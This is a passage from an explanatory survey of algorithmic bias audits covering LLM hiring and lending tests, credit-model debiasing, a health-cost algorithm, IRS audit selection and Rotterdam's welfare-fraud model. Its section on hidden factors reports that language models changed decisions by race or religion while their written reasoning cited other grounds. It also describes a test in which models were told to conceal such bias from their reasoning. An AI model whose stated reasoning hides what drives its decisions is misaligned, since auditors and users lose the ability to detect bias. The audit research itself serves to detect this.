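| University admissions | 1,500 | 3 models (2.6–6.0) | 4 models (2.6–5.8) | None |

All the effects of sex favoured women, and all the effects of race favoured Black or other minority applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for older biases, but have no direct evidence. One could test the idea by comparing a model before and after such training.

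They use "bias" to mean only that a factor systematically shifts decisions, and leave others to judge whether the shift is unfair. Good English, for example, might be a reasonable requirement for some jobs but is harder to justify as a reason to approve a loan.

Spanish fluency could be a useful skill, a proxy for ethnicity, or both. Arcuschin and colleagues added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to 200 résumés and tested four models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points in all four, while French and German had little effect. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, since a general preference for languages should have helped French and German speakers too. However, none of these results passed the stricter statistical test, and the experiment did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which Spanish fluency had originally stood out.

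### Factors missing from the written reasoning

When Arcuschin and colleagues added a sentence about religion to loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the stated reason for the refusal was the applicant's debts, while the stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed those debts.

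Another pair concerned a janitor with an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, and its reasoning described the income as "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud. When the application described him as African American, the model approved him, and its reasoning described the income as strong. Race had an effect of 6 points across the whole test, but the model's reasoning almost never mentioned it.

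Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the reasoning of models with significant race or sex gaps in their decisions. In all 63 résumés they examined where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, the reasoning gave other grounds, so an employer who checked only the reasoning would not have detected the bias.

A factor can affect decisions even if Arcuschin and colleagues' method does not report it. The method discards factors that are cited in the model's reasoning, and these can have larger effects than the ones it reports. In hiring, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but it did not count as a hidden factor because 79% of the relevant responses cited it. The method found no hidden factors for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, largely because demographics came up so often in its reasoning. One race-related factor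 came up in 67.5% of its responses to unedited applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. An auditor who wants to measure proxy use should therefore keep the cited factors.

Using a model to read the reasoning also causes errors. On 100 responses, the model that Arcuschin and colleagues used agreed with human readers 84% of the time. It sometimes counted a passing mention as a reason, including cases where Grok's reasoning described an applicant's background as irrelevant. It can also miss reasoning that cites a proxy for a factor instead of the factor itself. In a separate test, the researchers instructed a model to favour or reject certain applicants and not to reveal this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of 40 such instructions.

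### What else an edit changes

An edit can change more than the auditor intends. When Arcuschin and colleagues tried to vary the prestige of an applicant's university, some edits replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a shorter degree from a community college. Edits meant to change an applicant's age also changed their experience. The automatic check removed 42% of proposed factors for reasons like these, but some flawed edits passed. In a pair meant to compare casual with formal writing, the casual applicant wanted a loan for a relaxing holiday, while the formal applicant wanted one for a family holiday.

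Changing a name to signal a different group can also change its associations with age, class and region. If an auditor uses only one name for each group, a model's reaction to that name will look like a reaction to the group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, therefore recommend using several. Some of Arcuschin and colleagues' edits added a Black fraternity to a résumé, which also adds evidence of social activity. Adding a sentence that states a loan applicant's religion also makes the application unusual, because few applicants would volunteer it.

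Different ways of indicating the same group can produce opposite results. When Nguyen and Tan tested a Gemma model with names alone, it favoured White applicants. When they stated each applicant's race instead, it admitted 19% of White applicants, compared with 57% of Black and 71% of Latino applicants. Young and Matthews cite an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signs of the same group also led to different conclusions about bias. An audit that states race may therefore not show how a model treats applications where only a name suggests it.

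The rest of the prompt matters too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some models favoured non-White candidates when a job advert used inclusive language, and disadvantaged them when it used coded language about cultural fit. Young and Matthews also cite a study by Vohra and Ravikiran in which asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them made as much difference as the applicants' names. An auditor should therefore test with the firm's actual prompt and retest whenever it changes.

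### Results for newer models

The direction of racial gaps has changed since 2023. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was Black-associated or White-associated. GPT-3.5-turbo, from May 2023, accepted only the application with the White-associated name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black-associated name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. A comparable experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black-associated names, by up to 3 points, and four had no significant gap. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

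These later results may be too reassuring. Gao and colleagues used a short prompt that asked for a yes-or-no answer. It didn't include the company culture details or strict selection that brought back gaps in Karvonen and Marks's experiments. A model that treats names equally under a short prompt might not do so in an employer's real system.

Young and Matthews tested 17 models on decisions about pain treatment. They varied the patient's race and sex in each case, sometimes stating them and sometimes using only a name. None of their 1,386 comparisons showed a difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. The results were precise for pain ratings but less so for prescriptions, and an earlier test of four models could not rule out differences of about 20 points in opioid decisions. Differences between models were much larger. The same White male patient received the high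 opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

The newest models in these audits date from April 2026, so the results may not apply to those released later in the year.

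## What happens when a detected proxy is removed or disclosed

Lenders have traditionally tried to narrow gaps between groups by deleting proxies from a model's inputs and retraining it. Researchers from FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, and Stanford's business school tested this practice on credit risk models. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022) report that it did little for fairness and often made the models much less accurate.

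### Deleting the inputs behind a gap

Blattner, Stark and colleagues trained four models on a credit bureau's records of US consumers from 2009 to 2017, ranging in complexity from a logistic regression with more than forty inputs to a neural network with several hundred. Seven companies then applied their diagnostic software to the models: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, updated report, 2023). The researchers also ran three open-source tools, SHAP, LIME and permutation importance.

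The companies listed the ten inputs that contributed most to the differences between groups. Four of them went on to recommend fairer versions of the models, using any method they liked. The researchers compared these versions on three measures:

- The adverse impact ratio is the minority approval rate divided by the majority's, the figure that the four-fifths rule tests.
- The standardised mean difference is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of all scores.
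- The AUC here measures how well a model ranks defaulters as riskier than borrowers who repay.

Two of the recommendations evaluated in FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) were to delete the inputs most closely related to the disparities. Neither improved fairness significantly, and both made the model less accurate. Automated searches for alternative models narrowed the disparities more and reduced accuracy less. The differences were modest in absolute terms. The report plots the results on scales from 0.72 to 0.80 for the adverse impact ratio and from 0.855 to 0.870 for the AUC.

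Some of the tools did find inputs with a large effect on disparities, so poor diagnosis doesn't seem to explain the failure. However, the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs, so the companies could not use their knowledge of lending to choose which to delete. The study therefore tested a fairly mechanical version of the practice. The researchers had also built one of the successful automated methods themselves.

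### Why the gap comes back

Deleting an input does little if other inputs carry the same information. Suppose a lender predicts risk from four inputs. Three are records of payments made 30, 60 and 90 days late. Each measures an applicant's tendency to pay late, plus a random error that varies as much as the tendency itself. The fourth is the applicant's debts, which affect risk as much as late payment does but are unrelated to late payment or group membership. The tendency to pay late is on average 12 points, or one standard deviation, higher in group B than in group A.

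The most accurate linear model gives each of the three late-payment records a weight of a quarter. The average score is then 9 points higher in group B, and an attribution assigns 3 of those points to each record. If the lender deletes the 30-day record and retrains the model, the gap only falls to 8 points, because retraining raises the weights on the other two records from a quarter to a third. If those weights had stayed at a quarter, the gap would have fallen to 6.

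The model also becomes less accurate, because it now has two noisy measurements of late payment instead of three. It explains 83.3% of the variation in risk, down from 87.5%. Deleting all three records would close the gap, but the model would then explain only 50%.

If another input matches the deleted one exactly, as the loyalty card matches the postcode, the retrained model can make the same decisions as before. Large credit models contain many inputs that match each other almost as closely. FinRegLab found that diagnostic tools gave more similar results about which inputs mattered once the researchers had grouped related ones, such as the different records of late payment. It warns against treating one input in such a group as the only cause of the model's behaviour.

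### Searching for a different model

The automated methods changed many parts of a model at once. One, joint optimisation, trains the model to minimise a weighted sum of its prediction error and the standardised mean difference. Raising the weight on the mean difference produces models with smaller gaps and, usually, lower accuracy. Another added adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses disparities in the first model's predictions and feeds the result back into training. A third tried many combinations of inputs and training settings without using group data, and a separate team checked the resulting models for fairness.

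In the late-payment example, such a search can do better than deletion. The lender could keep all four inputs and give each late-payment record about 14% less weight.

| Model | Standardised mean difference | Variation in risk explained |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 0.57 | 87.5% |
| 30-day record deleted, model retrained | 0.52 | 83.3% |
| All inputs kept, less weight on late payment | 0.52 | 87.0% |

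Both changes narrow the gap by the same amount, but deletion reduces accuracy about eight times as much because it forces one weight all the way to zero. Near the most accurate model, small changes to the weights can narrow the gap with almost no effect on accuracy.

The automated methods also worked on a second set of applicants with a different composition. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* adds that no method was best in every case, because the ranking depended on the type of model and the measure of fairness. FinRegLab still wants research on whether the loss of accuracy falls mainly on particular subgroups.

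Joint optimisation and adversarial debiasing use data on group membership during training, although the finished model does not need that data to score an applicant. Some lenders worry that using it in training is disparate treatment. FinRegLab reports that others have become more comfortable with it, but allow only their compliance teams to use these methods.

### Adjusting the input

A lender can also alter a proxy instead of deleting it. Sharma's example is the length of a person's credit history, which helps predict default but also reveals age. Someone with 45 years of credit history is almost certainly over 60. If the lender recorded every history above some limit as equal to the limit, the input would still distinguish new borrowers from established ones but reveal less about who is old.

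Sharma's feature adjuster generalises this idea:

adjusted input = original input + g(other inputs)

The function g uses the non-proxy inputs to calculate a correction for each person. It is trained to reduce the largest share of group members in any region of the adjusted input, which is the quantity that Sharma's distributional proxy test measures. A penalty on large corrections keeps the adjusted input close to the original. Training requires group membership data, but using the trained adjuster does not.

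Sharma tried this on the California income data, where having no high-school diploma was a proxy for belonging to "some other race". Deleting education lowered the income model's AUC by about 0.010. One version of the adjuster kept 77% of education's contribution to AUC while lowering the largest group share from 29% to 16%, not far above the group's 12% share of the population. Adding random noise to education was much less effective, because enough noise to lower the share to 20% made education useless for predicting income.

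The income model receives the adjusted input together with all the inputs from which g calculated the correction. A sufficiently flexible model could therefore compute the correction, subtract it and recover the original input. This may help explain why accuracy holds up so well, but it also means that the inputs together can reveal as much about group membership as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with single inputs and recommends separate checks for disparate impact.

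### Reweighing the records

Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose 100 of the 500 past borrowers in group A defaulted, and 200 of the 500 in group B. If default had no connection with group, each group would have had 150 defaults. Reweighing therefore counts each default in A as 1.5 cases and each default in B as 0.75, and adjusts repaid loans similarly. For a model trained on the weighted records, inferring the group is less useful for predicting default.

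*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (2026) tests this on 20,000 applications to an online lender in southern Europe. Membership in the disadvantaged group was estimated from surnames and postcodes. With a logistic regression, reweighing raised the disparate-impact ratio (also called the adverse impact ratio) from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered the AUC from 0.734 to 0.723. A neural network had a higher AUC of 0.792 but a ratio of only 0.58. Adversarial debiasing, applied to a tree-based model, gave a ratio of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.765.

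These results would be encouraging, but some of the study's figures contradict each other. It reports that the original logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 5.7 percentage points less often than other applicants, and at 0.67 times their rate. These figures imply approval rates of about 12% and 17%. The study counts a prediction of repayment as an approval, and about 85% of applicants repaid, so a model with those approval rates would be wrong about at least two-thirds of applicants. Yet the reported accuracy is 78.5%. According to the study, group membership was also not an input, but the study lists a coefficient for it.

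Blattner and colleagues provide better evidence, and they judged reweighing less favorably. One company in their study recommended new weights for the training records, but the automated searches outperformed this method too.

### When the model is blind to race and gender

All these remedies assume that a model should depend less on group membership. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found that a large US online lender's predictions were wrong partly because its model did not take race and gender into account. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that the lender made in 2019, and had access to every input in its risk model.

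If a lender in a competitive market prices risk correctly, it should earn about the same return from each group. The lender in this study earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% from men and 9.1% from women. Black borrowers and men were therefore paying less than their risk would justify, compared with other borrowers.

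Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations. The lender might have accepted lower returns from safer borrowers, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, and the lender had set relatively high target returns for them. Some groups might also have been better at shopping around, but the same pattern remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what the returns would have been if everyone had taken the first offer.

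That left errors in the risk predictions. The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs, without race or gender. This blind model underestimated default rates for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated them for women. The lender's own model seems to have made similar errors, because among borrowers paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

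Adding race and gender to the model corrected these errors. It would also have changed who got a loan:

| | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial groups | +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

The AUC rose only slightly, from 0.665 to 0.667. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that race and gender made no difference to the predictions.

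The race data came from BISG, which may have affected the result. Because BISG uses addresses, the model that received its estimates also received information about neighbourhoods. Part of the apparent correction for race could therefore be a correction for neighbourhood. Coots and colleagues point out that errors in BISG could also have made the disparities look smaller than they were.

### Blindness against calibration

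A model is calibrated for a group if its predictions match what happens in that group. For example, about 10% of the women it gives a 10% risk of default should default. A blind model may not be able to do this for every group. The blind price in North charged by the earlier insurer whose costs depend only on group was too high for members of A and too low for members of B. To match the costs of both groups, the insurer would have to charge by group.

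Removing the inference about group membership, as the averaged price does, makes predictions even less accurate. Similarly, if the online lender deleted more inputs that correlate with race or gender, its model would have less information about how risk differs between groups, and its errors for Black borrowers and for women would probably grow.

Calibration can also conflict with equalising approval rates. A model chosen for a higher adverse impact ratio would tend to approve more Black applicants, whereas the calibrated model would approve fewer. Which model is fairer depends on whether fairness means similar approval rates, similar prices for people with similar risks, or decisions made without regard to race and gender.

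Coots and colleagues favour the second standard, at least for pricing. They argue that US courts accept only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal loan terms, so the errors they found could amount to disparate impact. But a lender that corrected them by using race and gender would be committing disparate treatment. The lender could instead look for other inputs that explain the remaining differences in risk, though Coots and colleagues do not know what these would be or whether a lender could collect them.

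### Telling the people who decide

When a person makes the final decision, a firm can keep the model and warn that person about the proxy. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested whether this helps. They recruited 369 people in the United States through an online platform and kept the responses of the 350 who were attentive. They did not require lending experience.

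The participants judged real loan applications from the lending website Prosper, to which the researchers had added an invented detail. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the university the applicant had attended, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The researchers had arranged the data so that women repaid on time less often than men, and trained models that reproduced the difference.

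Each participant judged ten applications, received a warning and then judged ten more. In each set, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women, a ratio of 0.67. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input contributed to the prediction. All participants learned from the warning that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Some of those who saw universities also learned which ones were associated with women, while the rest received only a general warning about proxies.

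The table shows how participants' opinions and decisions changed. Participants rated the model's fairness from 1 to 5. The approval ratio is women's approval rate divided by men's. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Change | Fairness rating | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Chart added, gender shown | −0.89* | −0.13* |
| Chart added, university shown | +0.11 | −0.10* |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, university shown without chart | −0.42* | +0.06 |
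| Bias disclosed, university shown with chart | −0.43* | +0.10* |
| Bias and correlation disclosed, university shown with chart | −0.66* | +0.16* |

Participants noticed that the model was unfair when the chart showed it using gender, but not when the chart showed it using university. In both cases, the chart led them to approve fewer women, which made their decisions less equal. Their written comments suggest one reason is that those who saw the chart sometimes came to rate a women's college as the model did. One wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college".

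Disclosing both the bias and the correlation made participants who had seen universities more critical of the model, whether or not they had the chart. Their decisions became significantly more equal only if they also had the chart, which showed where the proxy had affected a prediction. Even then, the disclosure mostly undid the harm the chart had caused. Participants with the chart and both disclosures had an approval ratio only 0.03 higher than those with neither, and the difference was not significant. Goyal and colleagues therefore do not recommend the combination as a way to make decisions fairer, but they do recommend disclosure for firms that already use explanations.

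Some participants recognised the bias but still agreed with the model. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to". Others could not remember which colleges were for women, so a label beside each college might work better than a single briefing.

The effects of disclosure are less certain than those of the chart. Goyal and colleagues compared the same people before and after the warning, and everyone received some kind of warning. Practice or the survey between the two sets, which asked whether the model was fair, could therefore explain part of the change. Accuracy also fell by about 2 points after the full disclosure with the chart, partly because of the design, which used altered data in which women were less likely to repay on time. The participants faced the same conflict as the online lender, since approving more women meant departing from the recorded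 risk.

### The duty to look for an alternative

Better search methods matter legally because a US lender can lose a disparate-impact case if a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same business purpose. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) reported that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expected lenders to search for such alternatives themselves. FinRegLab had found in 2023 that many lenders put little effort into this search. Regulators had not said how much accuracy a lender must give up, or whether a model counts as an alternative if it helps one group and harms another.

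FinRegLab reports a suggestion to use the lender's own accuracy standards. Many lenders already set a range of acceptable accuracy when they validate a model. Any fairer model within that range would count as an alternative, and the lender could not easily object that it was too inaccurate.

The bureau's 2026 rule removed the main federal reason for lenders to search for less discriminatory alternatives, but from January 2027 lenders in Illinois may have to prove that none exists. A failed search is weak proof, because a better search might have succeeded. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that either produces a fairer model with no loss of performance or certifies that none exists.

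Such a certificate covers only the kinds of model that the search considered. Suppose the invented lender needs to approve 750 of its 1,000 applicants. Each combination of postcode and income contains 250 people, so a rule that treats everyone in a combination alike must refuse exactly one of the four. Every such rule produces a gap of 30 points in one direction or the other, so a search limited to these rules would find no alternative with a smaller gap. However, the lender could approve all 500 high-income applicants and choose 250 of the low-income ones by lottery, which would give both groups an approval rate of 75%. Whether this serves the lender's purpose equally well depends on whether low-income applicants in South repay as often as those in North.

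## Harms that come from the target, the objective or the data

A model can harm a group because of the target variable it predicts, even if none of its inputs looks like a proxy. People looking for a fairer model usually keep the same target and try another way to predict it, but predicting a flawed target more accurately may not help.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, many health systems use a commercial model to decide who should get one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined such a model at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors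 to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

The model used insurance claims data from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its target was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and its predictions were about right for both races. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, costs in that following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

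Several of the tests described so far would have found no sign of harm to Black patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those with the top 3% of scores, so the model selected them about 1.6 times as often as White patients. Under the four-fifths rule, White patients would have appeared disadvantaged, since their selection rate was about 63% of the rate for Black patients. Adding race as an input would probably have changed little, because Black and White patients with the same score already had similar costs. Diagnoses and past costs are also obvious inputs for a model that predicts future costs.

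Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with patients' health, which they measured using diagnoses, laboratory results and blood pressure readings. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

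Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but insured people may still lack transport or childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that distrust and doctors' attitudes reduce the care that Black patients receive. An accurate prediction of cost therefore tends to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. Black patients were selected more often only because they were sicker on average, and still less often than their health would justify. Nobody could have found this problem by reading the list of inputs, because it came from how cost relates to health in each group.

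To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model would probably not achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance, and did not add sick White patients who were also below the threshold.

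A more realistic test was to train three new models, none with race as an input, to predict different targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
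| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Each of these targets is a defensible measure of who would benefit from the programme, but the share of Black patients was almost twice as high under the last as under the first.

Doctors made many of the final decisions but corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9%.

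The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost. With this target and the same inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

### When more inputs make a model worse

A firm that has data only on the wrong target may do better to leave some inputs out. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, explain when this happens. Among people who are alike on all the other inputs, an extra input may go with a higher value of the recorded target but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. Adding that input will generally make predictions of the true outcome worse.

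Suppose a court wants to predict offences but has records only of arrests. Half of offences in a heavily policed area lead to an arrest, compared with a quarter elsewhere. Two people have two past arrests each, so the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed four offences and the other eight. If the average person commits four, and people's future conduct falls halfway between their own past and that average, the first person will commit four more offences and the second six. These will lead to 2 and 1.5 arrests on average. A model trained on these records will therefore rank the first person as the higher risk if it uses the area, and rank the two equally if it uses only past arrests, although the second person will commit more offences.

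Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic version of Obermeyer and colleagues' data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs, including race, age, sex and past costs, and another to predict it from only 128 of these, all measures of current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year, and more Black patients.

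Deleting inputs worked here, although it did little for the credit models in the previous section. Deleting them made the model rely on illness, which matched the programme's purpose better than cost did. An auditor who chose inputs to delete by their correlation with race might have removed some of the health measures instead, since Black patients in the hospital data had higher rates of diabetes and high blood pressure.

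Errors in an input are easier to correct, as long as the target is right. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) suggests giving the model group membership, so that it can interpret the same recorded value differently for each group. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, family history of disease was under-reported to different degrees by race, and a model without race underestimated the risk for Black participants. Adding race raised the share of Black people in the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. Adding race would not have fixed the health programme's model, because it would only have improved the prediction of cost.

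### Choosing which taxpayers to audit

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race and, according to the government, does not consider where they live when it chooses whom to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nevertheless found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million returns for 2014 and estimated race from names and addresses, using the version of BISG that includes first names.

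The range comes from two calculations. Weighting each return by the probability that the taxpayer was Black gave a gap of 0.81 percentage points, and regressing audits on that probability gave a gap of 1.34 points. Judging by North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it. Kallus and colleagues' method, which requires fewer assumptions, would have given a range too wide to show even which group the IRS audited more.

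Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that the IRS pays as a refund if it exceeds the tax owed. On the lower estimate, the agency audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Black claimants were also more likely to be audited than other claimants who had underreported their tax by a similar amount.

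Elzayn and colleagues then compared two possible objectives for the audits. The first is to detect as much underreported tax as possible, from any source. The second is to detect only overclaimed refundable credits, which public documents describe as the aim of the main programme for auditing these claimants. For each objective, the researchers ranked returns once by the actual errors and once by a model's predictions of them. No agency could use the actual errors to choose audits, but ranking by them shows what would happen with perfect prediction. The table gives the resulting audit rates if the overall rate stayed the same.

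| How the agency chooses returns | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, actual | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, actual | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the objective reverses the gap because the two objectives target different mistakes. The largest sums come from people who hide so much business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and they are disproportionately not Black. Overclaimed credits often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. An estimated 26.6% of Black claimants made an error about a dependant, compared with 16.3% of others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that this difference is partly because the rules can stop someone from claiming an unmarried partner's child,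 and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

The objective does not explain the whole gap. Even perfect detection of overclaimed credits would leave a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 2 points in the actual audits. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records that the IRS uses to check claims are more often missing the father's name when the taxpayer is Black. The evidence about the agency's objective is also partly indirect, because the IRS keeps its selection methods confidential. The strongest evidence is that the simulated model for predicting overclaimed credits produced almost the same gap as the real audits.

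A new objective would also raise the share of audited claimants who have substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of them costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax detected would exceed the extra cost, but with its current staff the IRS would probably have to audit fewer claimants.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns that the IRS chose to examine. Elzayn and colleagues could test other objectives because they used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the agency had selected at random. Most lenders have no similar random sample. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

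The invented lender refuses all 250 low-income applicants in South, of whom 200 belong to group B. Suppose that 80% of the applicants in every category would repay. The lender then approves 90% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 60% of those in group B. This difference can't be seen in the lender's records, because they show repayment only for people who received loans, so the approval rate for known good borrowers is 100% in both groups.

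This problem affects any measure that depends on repayment. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that it does not affect approval rates, because the lender knows whom it approved. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a model can pass a test based on repayment among past borrowers and fail it among future applicants.

Lenders often fill the gap by estimating how refused applicants would have behaved. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this practice, known as reject inference. The invented lender could assume that low-income applicants in South would repay as often as those in North, but whether they would is what it needs to know to justify refusing them. It could find out by lending to 50 of the 250 at random. If 40 repaid and 10 defaulted, it would estimate a repayment rate of 80%, give or take about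 11 percentage points. When people make the decisions, some randomness may already exist, for example if one loan officer is more lenient than another.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

A model that detects fraud has a similar problem, because it learns from past investigations. From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used such a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and the code that built it. The city refused to provide the training data but accidentally included it in files containing charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains how the journalists tested all 315 inputs.

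The journalists made copies of the data that differed in one respect, such as one where everyone was a man and another where everyone was a woman, and compared the model's scores. About 20 inputs concerned language. People were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged when everyone was given poor Dutch as when everyone was given good Dutch. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has said that selecting people as high-risk by language is indirect discrimination based on origin. Language also affected other inputs. For instance, people with weak Dutch were less likely to have a caseworker's comment on their attitude, and the lack of a comment slightly raised the score for one profile that the journalists tested.

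The training data had faults that could not be seen from the list of inputs. About half the people in the data had broken the rules, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients. Some people in the data had been investigated after anonymous tips, and others because the city chose to examine a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. If tips uncover more violations than those group investigations, and more of the tips concern women, the model will associate being a woman with fraud even if men and women break the rules equally often. Retraining the model on the investigations that follow can reinforce such errors, as the next section explains.

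Age had by far the most influence on the suspicion scores, and younger people tended to score highest. Yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880.

Even with this much access, Braun and colleagues could not tell whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. The city withheld the record of who had committed fraud, citing privacy, and the journalists did not know which people the city had investigated at random. They could show that poor Dutch raised a person's score, but not whether people with poor Dutch broke the rules more often. The "fraud" label also included unintentional mistakes, so a high score did not necessarily mean that a person had been dishonest.

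Rotterdam accepted the main findings and said its own tests had led it to similar conclusions. It had changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it in 2021, and concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Lighthouse Reports says the city never ran that test. Amsterdam later spent years trying to build an unbiased model for the same purpose, which the next section covers.

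### From a surprising input to a faulty target

Examining inputs can still help find faults of this kind. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue that scrutinising Rotterdam's input categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare could have identified the model's biases before the city used it. Their argument is convincing for the language inputs, but the categories would not have shown that young people were missing from the data.

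Attribution methods can go further by showing which inputs affect the scores most. An auditor who learned that age mattered most in Rotterdam would have a reason to count the young people in the training data. In the health programme, a doctor who saw that past spending outweighed some diagnoses might have asked why and discovered that the model predicted cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues similarly advise caution about inputs with no direct connection to the risk in question. But attributions can only prompt such questions, and someone who already accepted cost as the target would find it reassuring that past spending contributed heavily to the scores.

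An auditor needs a separate measure of what the decision is meant to achieve, such as illness or total tax owed, and must link it to people's scores and group membership. The measure must also cover people the model would not select. Obermeyer and colleagues had hospital records for patients at every score, and Elzayn and colleagues had random audits. For Rotterdam, the results of the city's random investigations would have been the most useful addition. The auditor should also find out how each person entered the training data.

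Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample, which can be too small to train a model, and using it to compare models trained on the more convenient target. Someone must still decide which outcome to measure, since even health has no single definition.

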